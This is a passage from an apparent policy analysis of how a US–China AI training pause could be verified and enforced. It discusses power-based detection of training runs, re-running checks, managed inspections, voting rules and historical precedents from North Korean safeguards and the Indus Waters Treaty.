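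Inspectors could learn more from the wiring. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together. This design would probably take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. Like the 1985 rule on air-defence radars, it would make compliance depend on equipment rather than purpose.

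Some methods of verifying chip use try to recognise training from the electricity it uses. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a way to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. A basic meter outside the operator's control could supply the readings.

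In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings of permitted work. Of the eight ways they then tried to hide the training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded, and it hid up to 73% of the recordings. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train a model equally well.

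Even that false-alarm rate, if it applied to each day of monitoring, could keep a commission busy, because 100 compliant data centres would set off about 36 alarms a year. There could be more in practice, since other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector. The evidence comes from a mathematical model of a data centre, not from measurements of a real one.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach and taught a monitor to recognize permitted work. He measured the current flowing into a single AI chip, recorded its declared work, and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

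The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making this recording, the monitor can later classify training as normal. In one test, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training because the data used to set its alarm level included 90 seconds of training. Testing the monitor on undisguised training did not reveal the fault. The panel would therefore have to control the chip's software during the recording, and State B would have to allow this.

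*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) objected that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion. Kimpson's experiments partly address this, but he used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector. He also did not record reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text and might look more like permitted work.

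**Supervised re-running.** The panel could test a declared computation by repeating part of it. During training, operators save copies of the model at intervals. The panel would choose an interval, load the earlier copy, repeat the recorded steps on the recorded data, and check whether the result matched the later copy. For a model in everyday use, the panel could enter old prompts again and compare the new answers with the old ones.

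The panel would need to check only a sample of the recorded intervals. If 5% of them were false, a random choice of 60 would include at least one false interval about 95% of the time. State B would have to hand over hashes of all its records before it learned which intervals the panel had chosen; otherwise, it could repair only those.

Only three of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include re-running, and the method is not ready for use. The same calculation can give slightly different results each time, because computers round numbers and the order of the steps may change. Baker and colleagues also see a need for tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The largest obstacle may be finding somewhere to do the re-running. Neither government would send its best models to the other's computers, so they would need a data centre that both trusted, which Scher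 and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Re-running jobs also can't reveal work that State B left out of the log. Baker and colleagues would therefore also use power sensors to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing.

**Interviews.** The panel could question engineers separately about who started a job, what it was for and why it stopped, then compare their answers with each other and with the logs. Interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on whether people can lie undetected. An engineer who expected punishment at home for a frank answer might also say little. The answers would probably be most useful for deciding which records to test.

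### Managed access in a data centre

Inspectors would need the computers running, so the host would have to protect its secrets in some other way. For example, a machine could examine the secrets and show people only the result. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test could output only a yes or no on whether the operator had complied, to limit what it might leak. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would install special verification hardware in data centres and run confidential checks in a separate facility that both sides had verified.

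Simpler limits would help until such systems exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues provide for lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive facilities. Some risks would remain. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could put a backdoor in jointly developed equipment, so both sides would want to take the panel's devices apart before using them.

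The parties would also have to decide how long an operator must keep its data. Baker and colleagues mention a storage period of perhaps days to protect confidentiality, but a complaint might arrive weeks after the suspicious activity. They estimate that storing usage data for a month adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so cost isn't a strong objection to keeping the data longer. The agreement could require an operator to keep its data for several months, encrypted and inside its own country, and forbid it to delete any data from the relevant period once a complaint arrived.

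### Satellite pictures of North Korea, 1992–1993

In 1992 the United States suspected North Korea of hiding plutonium and had to decide whether making its case was worth exposing intelligence. The IAEA could not easily find secret sites itself. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* explains that the agency relied on member states to detect them and share what they knew.

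In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. IAEA inspectors took samples, and their analysis pointed to several operations. The declared plutonium and the declared waste also didn't match. A former inspector recalls in PNNL's oral history, *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, that the North Koreans allowed the sampling without knowing how much the agency could learn from it.

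More waste might have shown how much plutonium was missing. In September two IAEA officials visited a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to have one storey and contained only military equipment. American satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that had since been buried. Other pictures showed a second site disappearing under soil, trees and shrubs. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the two places as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

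CIA analysts fought to keep the pictures secret until the CIA's director, Robert Gates, authorised their release, according to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004). On 22 February 1993, IAEA officials showed the pictures to their agency's 35-member board in a closed session. The audience included North Korean delegates and a representative of Libya, which was itself interested in nuclear weapons.

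North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the agency's reply that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the pictures. On 25 February the board, without a vote, called for access to both sites.

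The pictures only had to be enough to require an answer from North Korea, not to prove that it had hidden plutonium. Hans Blix, who led the agency, told the UN Security Council that there was such "prima facie evidence" of the sites' nuclear relevance. In the same briefing, which the IAEA (1993) published, he said that military objects did not make a site immune from inspection, though inspectors could take steps to protect legitimate secrets.

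The evidence convinced the board, but the agency still did not get access to the sites. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its agreement with the agency. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the plutonium programme but delayed access to the two sites for at least five years. In *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, Fischer (1997) called the pictures a useful precedent for sharing national intelligence with the agency and described the demand for a special inspection as very confrontational.

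An AI commission could use intelligence in a similar way. State A would tell the panel where to look, and the panel would base its findings on evidence it gathered itself, so State A could keep its source secret. This would be harder if the source were a whistleblower, because the location alone might identify them. North Korea would have learned less from the pictures, since it surely knew that American satellites were watching.

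The agency also had its own samples, because it had started inspecting declared sites before the dispute. The Arms Control Association article argues that these inspections did more than American satellite pictures to narrow the uncertainty about North Korea's nuclear past. An AI panel that began work only when a complaint arrived would have no earlier inspection results of its own to compare with State A's claims.

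### How much proof each response would need

The commission might well have ambiguous findings, such as an odd power reading and a missing log. Baker and colleagues list several responses of increasing severity, from a clarification request to partial penalties, and the commission would not need the same degree of certainty for each.

A simple formula shows why. Let *p* be the probability that State B is cheating, *F* the harm from a particular response if State B is innocent, and *M* the harm from withholding that response if State B is guilty. The response is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

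*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The table applies this to the responses that Baker and colleagues describe, and adds the end of the pause. The ratios are invented.

| Response | What it might involve | *F* to *M* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | State B explains an odd reading | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Closer investigation | The panel tests more racks, jobs or staff | 1 to 9 | 10% |
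| More intrusive checks | Experts read code that normally only machines examine | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Precautionary shutdown | The suspected cluster stops during the inquiry | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Partial penalty | State B loses the use of some chips | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| End of the pause | State A resumes training | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Some of these levels correspond to legal standards. Blix's "prima facie evidence" was a standard for opening a site and belongs near the top of the table. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", means over 50%, and the criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", is much higher. The MIRI draft's "credible evidence" could fall almost anywhere in this range, which is worrying in a clause that permits military force.

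With these ratios, the 30% suspicion in the opening example would justify reading State B's code but not shutting down its cluster. The two governments would probably disagree about the ratios. A government that feared superintelligence would kill everyone would set *M* very high and want a shutdown on slight evidence. One that ran hospitals or banks on the suspected cluster would set *F* higher. They could settle this more calmly before either was accused, by specifying in the agreement how strong the suspicion must be for each response.

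Partial penalties are the most debatable response. Baker and colleagues propose them to deter a state from carrying out a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones, none of which would justify a full penalty. But an honest state with poor records could be penalized repeatedly for things it had not done. Closer investigation is easier to defend because it might resolve the doubt, and the burden of it would still encourage State B to keep good records.

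The panel could report its confidence in each finding separately. The IAEA did not do this in 1993. Some North Korean explanations of minor discrepancies made sense, but according to Brookings the agency chose to "express certainty" in case North Korea used one small error to discredit its other findings. That was understandable when the main findings were strong. A panel using experimental methods would be wrong more often, and it could lose the trust of both governments after one confident mistake.

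### If the accused must prove its innocence

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short. If the accusing state had to prove a breach, the accused state could win by refusing access to the evidence. The IAEA's agreement with North Korea avoided this problem in Article 19, which let the agency's board report the country to the Security Council if the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. The board made that finding on 1 April 1993, alongside its finding of a breach, without having to show that any diversion had occurred.

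A similar rule for AI would give State B a strong reason to cooperate, but it could also condemn an honest state. State B might fully open a cluster to inspection and still be unable to prove what the chips had done, because the necessary checks are still at the research stage. It would be even less able to prove that it had no secret cluster anywhere in the country. And if a weak complaint were enough to shift the burden, State A could use complaints to force State B to open any laboratory State A wanted to see.

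The parties could divide the burden of proof instead. State A would first have to present a prima facie case about a particular site. State B would then have to account for that site's chips, using records the agreement required it to keep. Failing to produce them would itself be a breach, with a smaller penalty than for forbidden training. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation in this way, or treat it as a sign of a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

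A state's refusal to admit the panel is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose a cheating state would refuse 90% of the time, and an honest one would refuse 30% of the time to protect its secrets. If the panel initially put the probability of cheating at 30%, a refusal would raise it to about 56%. If good managed access cut honest refusals to 5%, the same refusal would raise the probability from 30% to about 89%.

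## Who decides, and whether the accused can block the decision

Even a strong technical report would have to go to a commission in which the accused state, State B, held half the votes. State B could block any finding against itself under either a consensus rule or a majority rule, because a majority of two members requires both votes.

Giving the chair a casting vote would not help if the two states took turns chairing. State A would bring its complaints while its own delegate presided, and it would win every one.

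The veto would also protect State B against only some responses. State B could stop State A from entering a data centre, reading job logs or having a cluster shut down, because each of these needs State B's cooperation. It could not stop State A from resuming training on its own chips, so the veto would block the milder responses and leave State A with the most drastic one.

### Four rules for the same vote

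The precedents used four different rules, which are easiest to compare by asking what happens if the accused votes no.

| Rule | Precedent | If the accused votes no | With only two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The US–Soviet commission; challenge inspections in MIRI's November 2025 draft | The decision fails | The accused can block everything |
| Majority with third parties | Site access under the Iran deal, by five votes out of eight | The others can outvote it | There is no majority without the accused |
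| Action unless a large majority objects | Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Its vote doesn't count, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council oppose it | The accuser always gets its inspection |
| Penalty unless a body votes to prevent it | Snapback under the Iran deal | The penalty takes effect unless the Security Council votes to continue relief | The accuser can always impose the penalty |

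The last two rules depend on third parties to stop an accuser from abusing the rules. A two-member body has no third parties, so reversing the default would transfer the veto from the accused to the accuser.

Letting an accusation alone trigger action might be acceptable for clarification requests and a limited number of inspections a year, because these would do little harm to an innocent state. It would be much harder to accept for penalties. If State A could shut down one of State B's clusters just by accusing it, State B would probably find grounds to accuse State A within days.

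Small procedural rules can also restore a veto that the voting rule has removed. The Iran deal's access vote had no quorum requirement, according to the text published by the EEAS, so members could not stop it by staying away. In world trade law before 1995, a government that lost a case could block the ruling because adopting it took a consensus. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing appeal judges still required a consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that lost could then block the ruling by appealing to a body that was unable to sit. If an AI agreement gave each side a veto over the choice of experts, an accused state could block a decision in much the same way.

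### Outside deciders on the Indus

In the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank helped negotiate, India and Pakistan agreed to let outsiders decide disputes they could not settle themselves. The treaty gave India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan the use of three western ones. The western rivers flow through Indian-held territory first, and India may build hydroelectric plants on them within strict design limits. Pakistan's complaints have mostly been about those limits, because a plant that can hold back more water gives India more control over when the water reaches Pakistan.

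*The Indus Waters Treaty* starts with a two-member commission. Under Article VIII, each government appoints one commissioner, ordinarily a high-ranking engineer. The two must meet at least once a year and whenever either asks. Either can also require a prompt inspection tour of a site to establish the facts, a right the American commissioner in Geneva never had.

Every question goes to the commissioners first, including whether there is a fact that "might constitute a breach". If they don't agree, the question becomes a "difference", and either commissioner can take a technical difference to a neutral expert. Other differences become "disputes", and one government invites the other to negotiate. It can demand a court of arbitration if the talks seem unlikely to succeed, or after a month if it thinks the other government is stalling.

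The accused commissioner can therefore refuse to agree, but this only sends the case to an outside expert or court. The World Bank appoints the expert and the court's chair when the parties ask (World Bank 2018). The expert's decision is binding, and the court decides by majority, with the chair breaking ties.

Under this arrangement, a neutral expert decided a case about the Baglihar dam in 2007, after about a year and a half, and a court decided one about the Kishenganga plant in 2013, after about three years. Chatham House's *Urgent mediation to save the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) judged that the procedure had worked relatively well for decades.

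### Two bodies for one dispute

The procedure stalled in 2016 in a dispute over the design of Kishenganga and of a larger plant at Ratle. On 19 August Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration, and on 4 October India asked for a neutral expert to answer largely the same questions. The treaty did not empower the World Bank to choose between the two requests. In December the Bank paused both and urged the governments to agree on one procedure, but they never did. India opened the Kishenganga plant in 2018, during the pause. The Bank lifted the pause in March 2022 and appointed both an expert and a chair for the court that October, more than six years after Pakistan's request.

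Each body then had to decide whether it was competent to hear the case. The court ruled unanimously in July 2023 that it was, and the expert, Michel Lino, found in January 2025 that he was too. Pakistan had asked him to treat the questions as disputes for the court, or at least to wait for the court's first rulings. He declined, according to *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025) by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which is the secretariat for both cases.

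India took part in the expert's case but not the court's. It maintained that creating the court was a serious breach of the treaty and that all the court's rulings were therefore void (Dawn's *Pakistan hails Hague court's supplemental award in Indus Waters case*). So India was willing to be bound by an engineer's answers to technical questions, provided it had chosen the procedure.

A similar argument could easily arise over AI. Whether two consecutive runs count as one is partly a technical question about the second run's starting point and partly a legal question about what the limit means. State A might call the dispute legal and State B might call it technical, each hoping to send it to the body it expects to rule more favorably. An AI agreement could avoid this by sending every complaint to a single body, which would decide what to refer to engineers or lawyers.

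The two Indus bodies eventually divided the work in roughly this way. The court has interpreted the treaty's design rules, while the expert is due to decide whether the two plants comply with them. In May 2026, the court ruled on how to calculate the amount of water a plant may store temporarily. This depends partly on the plant's planned generating capacity, so an inflated plan could justify a bigger store. The court required a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection that matches how the plant will actually run, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). It also presumed that India's forecast of demand complied if the plant supplied power when people needed it most. An AI agreement could include a similar presumption of compliance for data centres wired so that their chips can't efficiently train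 a large model together.

### India puts the treaty "in abeyance"

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied any involvement. On 23 April India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no provision for this, and under Article XII it stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it.

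India then asked Lino to suspend the case India had brought. He refused on 17 June, because agreeing would have let one party decide alone when the proceedings stopped and resumed. Ten days later the court ruled that a party cannot unilaterally remove the court's jurisdiction after a case has begun, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) explains. India withdrew from the expert's case too. Lino held the next meeting that November with only Pakistan present, and asked about India's written arguments as well as Pakistan's.

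India could not stop the proceedings, but it could withhold information. It did not send the updated building schedule for Ratle that Lino had requested, and he planned to decide without another site visit if India stayed away. He could do so because he had visited both plants in 2024 and already had India's written case. An AI panel would be in a much weaker position if the accused walked out and closed its data centres to inspectors.

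Lino also lacked the power to stop the building work. Pakistan had asked him to have India promise not to pour concrete up to a certain level of the Ratle spillway until at least 30 days after his second site visit. In April 2025 he replied that the treaty did not let him require this, although he expected India might finish the spillway before he ruled. He warned that India might have to alter completed work, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). India could in principle rebuild a spillway, but a state could not easily undo a training run once somebody had copied the model. An AI agreement would therefore need to specify who can order a halt.

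The court did impose a partial halt on 31 August 2026. It barred India from pouring concrete for the Ratle dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which is due around 16 July 2027. It also unanimously rejected every ground that might justify India's suspension of the treaty (Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026)). It concluded that the treaty remained fully in force.

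The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) reported the Indian foreign ministry's reply that the court's rulings "will have no effect on India's actions" on its projects. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported that India's terms had not changed by October. On 18 November, a Pakistani diplomat at the UN Security Council accused India of trying to "weaponize water", and India's ambassador called the accusation propaganda. Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026) described the treaty's data sharing and dispute procedures as frozen, which is too strong for the two outside cases because both have continued without India.

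Pakistan's government hopes the August ruling will help bring the two sides back to the treaty. Pakistan may have some time, because India is still years from being able to store or divert water on a large scale (Vatsa, 2026, *India-Pakistan Water Row*). By contrast, a state that ignored a ruling against an AI training run might need only weeks to finish the run.

The Indus case strongly supports moving a complaint forward automatically when two commissioners disagree, but it is less encouraging about binding rulings. India rejected the court from the start. A terrorist attack unrelated to dams then led India to leave the procedure it had chosen itself, much as China broke off maritime talks because of Taiwan.

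### Who could be neutral between Washington and Beijing

The World Bank could appoint a neutral expert because both governments had accepted that role in 1960 and many good dam engineers come from neither country. The court's five members are two Americans, a Belgian, a Jordanian and an Australian.

People who are both neutral and competent would be harder to find for an AI commission. Those who know most about training the largest models tend to work or have worked for American or Chinese companies, and some still own shares in them. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models, but Beijing would probably doubt its staff's neutrality because Britain is an American ally. Singapore and Switzerland have workable relations with both sides but much less experience of training models at this scale. Beijing might accept experts chosen by the United Nations, but the Trump administration,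 which opposes global AI rules, probably would not.

The experts may not need to be perfectly neutral. The two governments could agree on a list of acceptable experts before any dispute, when neither knew which of them would be accused first. If they failed to agree on appointments within a day or two of a complaint, an official both had accepted in advance could draw names from the list, so the accused could not block the appointments. The list would need regular additions, because the field changes quickly and experts change jobs.

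The number of outsiders would matter too. Suppose a panel had two members from each state, who always supported their own government, and one outsider. The outsider would decide every case alone. With three outsiders, either side would need two of them. If each outsider were right 80% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of cases. The improvement would be smaller if all three relied on the same faulty power meter. A larger panel would also be somewhat harder for either government to bribe or threaten.

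Either government might refuse to accept a binding verdict, even from a good panel. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected much of China's claim to the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and declared the ruling void.

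The United States and China have both complied with many WTO rulings, so they don't object to outside judges on principle. But the winner of a trade case can usually raise tariffs if the loser does not comply, and both sides can tolerate the result. A ruling that ordered either government to shut down a military data centre would be far more like the rulings that the United States rejected in the Nicaragua case and China rejected in the South China Sea case, which concerned security and territory.

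Washington and Beijing might accept binding answers to narrow questions about future conduct. An outside panel could rule that, from next month, a training run that starts from an earlier model counts as part of the run that produced that model. Neither state would have to admit a breach, and both would have to follow the same rule. But a state that had already trained a model this way could keep it, which the other might find intolerable.

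### Finding the facts without a verdict

Outsiders could instead report what happened and leave the consequences to the governments. The Permanent Court of Arbitration lists fact-finding among its services. The 1899 Hague Convention that created it also provided for commissions of inquiry whose reports were not binding.

Britain and Russia used such a commission after an incident in the North Sea in October 1904. Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died, and there was talk of war. The governments referred the matter to five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. In February 1905 the admirals reported that there had been no torpedo boats and that the firing was unjustified, but they took care to spare the Russian commander's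 reputation. Russia paid compensation.

The Russian admiral on the commission could not block the report, and his government could accept it without submitting to a court. The commission did more than find facts, however, because the governments had also asked the admirals to assign blame. Russia had never denied that its ships fired, so the inquiry was mainly about why they did. In an AI case, the accused might deny that any training took place.

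Engineers are better suited to finding facts than to giving a verdict. They could report that a cluster had carried out 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a single job, or that 20 million chip-hours were missing from its accounts, without saying whether State B had acted in bad faith. State B could then correct the problem without admitting a violation, as the Soviets did when they stopped the SA-5 radar activity. State A could still decide for itself whether State B's explanation was good enough.

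Finding the facts and judging a breach are nearly the same thing if the agreement has an exact limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a panel reports a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁶, anyone can see that the run exceeded it, so the accused state would fight the finding as hard as it would fight a verdict. If the limit is vague, the facts may settle very little, as the Americans found when they inspected the radar parts at Gomel. An exact limit would still be better for an AI agreement, but the agreement would have to exempt the panel's report from the commission's consensus rule so that the accused state could not block it.

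The panel could report on a fixed date whether or not its members agreed. Members would each sign the findings they accepted and explain any disagreement. The commission could discuss the report but not delay or rewrite it. State B's engineers could still dissent, but a lone dissent from a finding that every outsider had signed would look weak. If the outsiders were split, State A would have a good reason to be cautious.

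A non-binding report is also easier to ignore. State A might resume training even if the report cleared State B, or State B might continue the suspected activity even if the report did not clear it. A binding verdict would be almost as easy to ignore, since no police force could make either country obey it.

### The case for only talking

Some governments might prefer a commission that has no outsiders and issues no findings. The best argument for this is the US–Soviet commission of the 1970s, where most American complaints ended with a changed practice or an acceptable explanation. An accuser usually wants the suspicious activity to stop, or to learn that it was harmless, and neither requires a judge. A formal finding could make a settlement harder, much as Buchheim thought public accusations would.

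The Indus treaty also gives this view some support. The two governments spent years arguing over who should hear the case while India completed one of the plants. If the treaty had provided for neither an expert nor a court, the commissioners might have had more reason to bargain over the designs, though they had already discussed them for some time before 2016 without agreeing.

But the Americans could check the result of the talks with their own intelligence. Under an AI pause, State A could not confirm by satellite that a cluster had stopped training, so it would have to take the word of State B's delegates.

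Discussion might therefore be enough if the delegates had reliable facts. The two states could keep the consensus rule for interpreting the limits and agreeing on remedies, where neither is likely to accept being outvoted. But each state should be able to send the technical panel to inspect the other without the other's consent, up to a yearly limit, and the inspected state should have no vote on what the panel reports. This would require much less trust in outsiders than a binding court, though each government would still have to open some of its most secret buildings to people the other had helped choose.

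## Whether a ruling could come before training resumes

Even if the accused state could not block a panel, the panel would have to report before the accuser gave up waiting. To stop forbidden training, it would also have to report before the training ended. The time it has to do that depends largely on how many chips the accused is using.

Suppose a technician tells State A that State B has begun a secret training run at an undeclared site. The pause in this example forbids any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the limit in the MIRI drafts and a hundred times lower than the limit in the earlier example. State A complains the same morning. This is close to the best case for a commission, since State A would more likely hear of the run days or weeks after it began.

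The drafts measure clusters in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues rate at 990 trillion operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the limit in

10²⁴ / (100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 25,000 seconds

or about 7 hours. It would take 10,000 chips about 3 days, and 1,000 chips about 29 days. The drafts set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. The largest cluster would pass that in about 42 minutes.

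### The complaint on three timetables

Under MIRI's November 2025 draft, State B would have five days to explain itself. By then the largest cluster would have done about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 times the limit. If the council called for an inspection that day, State B would then have 24 hours to open the site, so inspectors could enter on day 6.

State A might save time by requesting an inspection immediately, since the draft does not seem to require it to wait for State B's explanation. If the council agreed at once, inspectors could enter on day 1. But the council acts by consensus, so both dates assume that State B would vote to inspect its own site. They are more plausible under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same deadlines but needs only a majority.

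As Hickey set out, the Iran deal allowed 35 days for the three stages before a dispute could go to the Security Council. In that time the largest cluster would do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Even then, State A might not have a ruling, only the right to decide for itself that the breach was significant and to act on that decision.

If a commission met twice a year, like the US–Soviet one, State A might file its complaint the day after a session closed and have to wait about six months for the next. For a complaint filed at a random time, the average wait would be three months. An extra session might open sooner, but the US–Soviet rules set no deadline for one.

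The table shows how much training each cluster would have done by these dates, as a multiple of the limit.

| Timetable | Day | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, immediate inspection | 1 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| MIRI draft, inspection after the reply | 6 | 21 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Iran deal, first stage only | 15 | 51 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Iran deal, all three stages | 35 | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
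| Twice-yearly commission, average wait | 91 | 310 | 31 | 3.1 |
| Twice-yearly commission, longest wait | 182 | 620 | 62 | 6.2 |

The MIRI rows show when inspectors could first enter the site, the Iran rows show when a stage of talks was due to end, and the last two rows show when the commission would next meet. Even under the MIRI draft, inspectors would need time to work once they were inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows its inspectors 84 hours.

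### Which breaches a commission could interrupt

Under any of these timetables, a training run on 100,000 chips would pass the limit before inspectors could stop it. They could stop a run on 10,000 chips only if they entered almost immediately. They would have a reasonable chance of stopping a run on 1,000 chips, because even the six-day procedure would leave State A about 23 days to notice the run and complain.

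The smallest clusters would give State A the most time, but it is least likely to notice them. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, even the estimate for 10,000 rests on a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest detectable site, and researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. A complaint about a 1,000-chip site would therefore probably depend on an informant.

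A ruling is more likely to come in time if the aim is to stop State B from finishing a powerful model, rather than from exceeding the limit. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A government willing to risk the agreement would probably want a much larger training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the largest cluster 29 days, so inspectors who arrived on day 6 would find it about a fifth complete. The same run would take more than nine months on 10,000 chips.

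A commission could interrupt many ambitious training runs, though usually after the breach had occurred. It would also have to secure any saved copies of the partly trained model, or State B could resume training it elsewhere.

A commission could judge short training runs only after they had finished. These include most further training of older models, and runs in which a large cluster goes slightly over the limit in an afternoon. A ruling could still require State B to delete the resulting model or give up some chips, but State A might doubt that State B had deleted every copy.

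Faster checks would help at declared sites. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could verify a state's declarations every few days instead of every few months, at a roughly proportional increase in cost. They doubt that saving a few more hours would be a priority if clarification and political deliberation took days anyway. That is reasonable for small clusters, but a large cluster could break the limit within those hours. It would be better to prevent runs on large clusters from starting, for instance with the tamper-proof locks on chips or servers that Baker and colleagues discuss as a future possibility.

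### How long the accuser should wait

Suppose State A has complained and must decide whether to wait or resume training now. Let *p* be the probability that State B is breaking the pause. Let *L* be the harm to State A from each day that State B trains while State A does not, and *C* the harm from ending the pause by mistake.

If State A waits *T* days, its expected loss is *pLT*. If it resumes at once, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*, because resuming is a mistake only if State B is innocent. Waiting is worthwhile when

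*pLT* < (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose that ending the pause by mistake would be as bad as 100 days of secret training by State B. State A could then justify waiting up to 400 days at *p* = 0.2, but only 25 days at *p* = 0.8. At the 30% suspicion in the opening example, the limit would be about 233 days.

By the same rule, a five-day wait would be worthwhile unless State A was more than 95% sure of a breach. The threshold falls to 74% for a 35-day wait and 35% for a six-month wait. An accuser might therefore wait for a commission that meets twice a year if it had only a vague suspicion, but not if it had good evidence.

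The value of *C* is invented, and the two governments might disagree about it. If State A feared losing the race much more than it valued the pause, it might set *C* at only 20 days of *L*, and its limits would fall to 80 days at *p* = 0.2 and 5 days at *p* = 0.8.

The rule's most serious omission is that waiting gains nothing if the commission reaches no finding. Let *q* be the probability that the commission would clear an innocent State B by day *T*, and suppose that State A would resume if it got no answer. The condition becomes

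*pLT* < *q*(1 − *p*)*C*

If *C* is again 100 days of *L* and *q* is 25%, the limits drop to 100 days at *p* = 0.2 and about 6 days at *p* = 0.8. If *q* is zero, State A should not wait at all. An innocent government would have good reason to help the panel clear it, which should raise *q*. But it might be unwilling to open a military site, or unable to prove much with inspection methods that are still experimental.

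The rule also treats *p* as fixed, but in practice State A would revise it as the case went on. A refusal to admit the panel could lead State A to cut short a wait that had seemed worthwhile at first.

The rule also does not account for State B's calculations. If an innocent State B expected State A to resume on day 25, it might resume on day 24. Both sides would be safer if neither could resume before a published date.

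### What a few weeks would cost

The loss from each day of delay depends on how quickly secret training could change the balance between the two states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a secret Chinese project closed that gap by one day for each day the United States waited, the lead would shrink by about 2% during a 5-day procedure, 16% during a 35-day procedure, and 85% during a six-month wait.

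If the United States were the accuser, it could probably wait a few weeks for a ruling. China would find waiting harder, because it would start behind and secret American training would widen the gap. The two governments may therefore want different deadlines.

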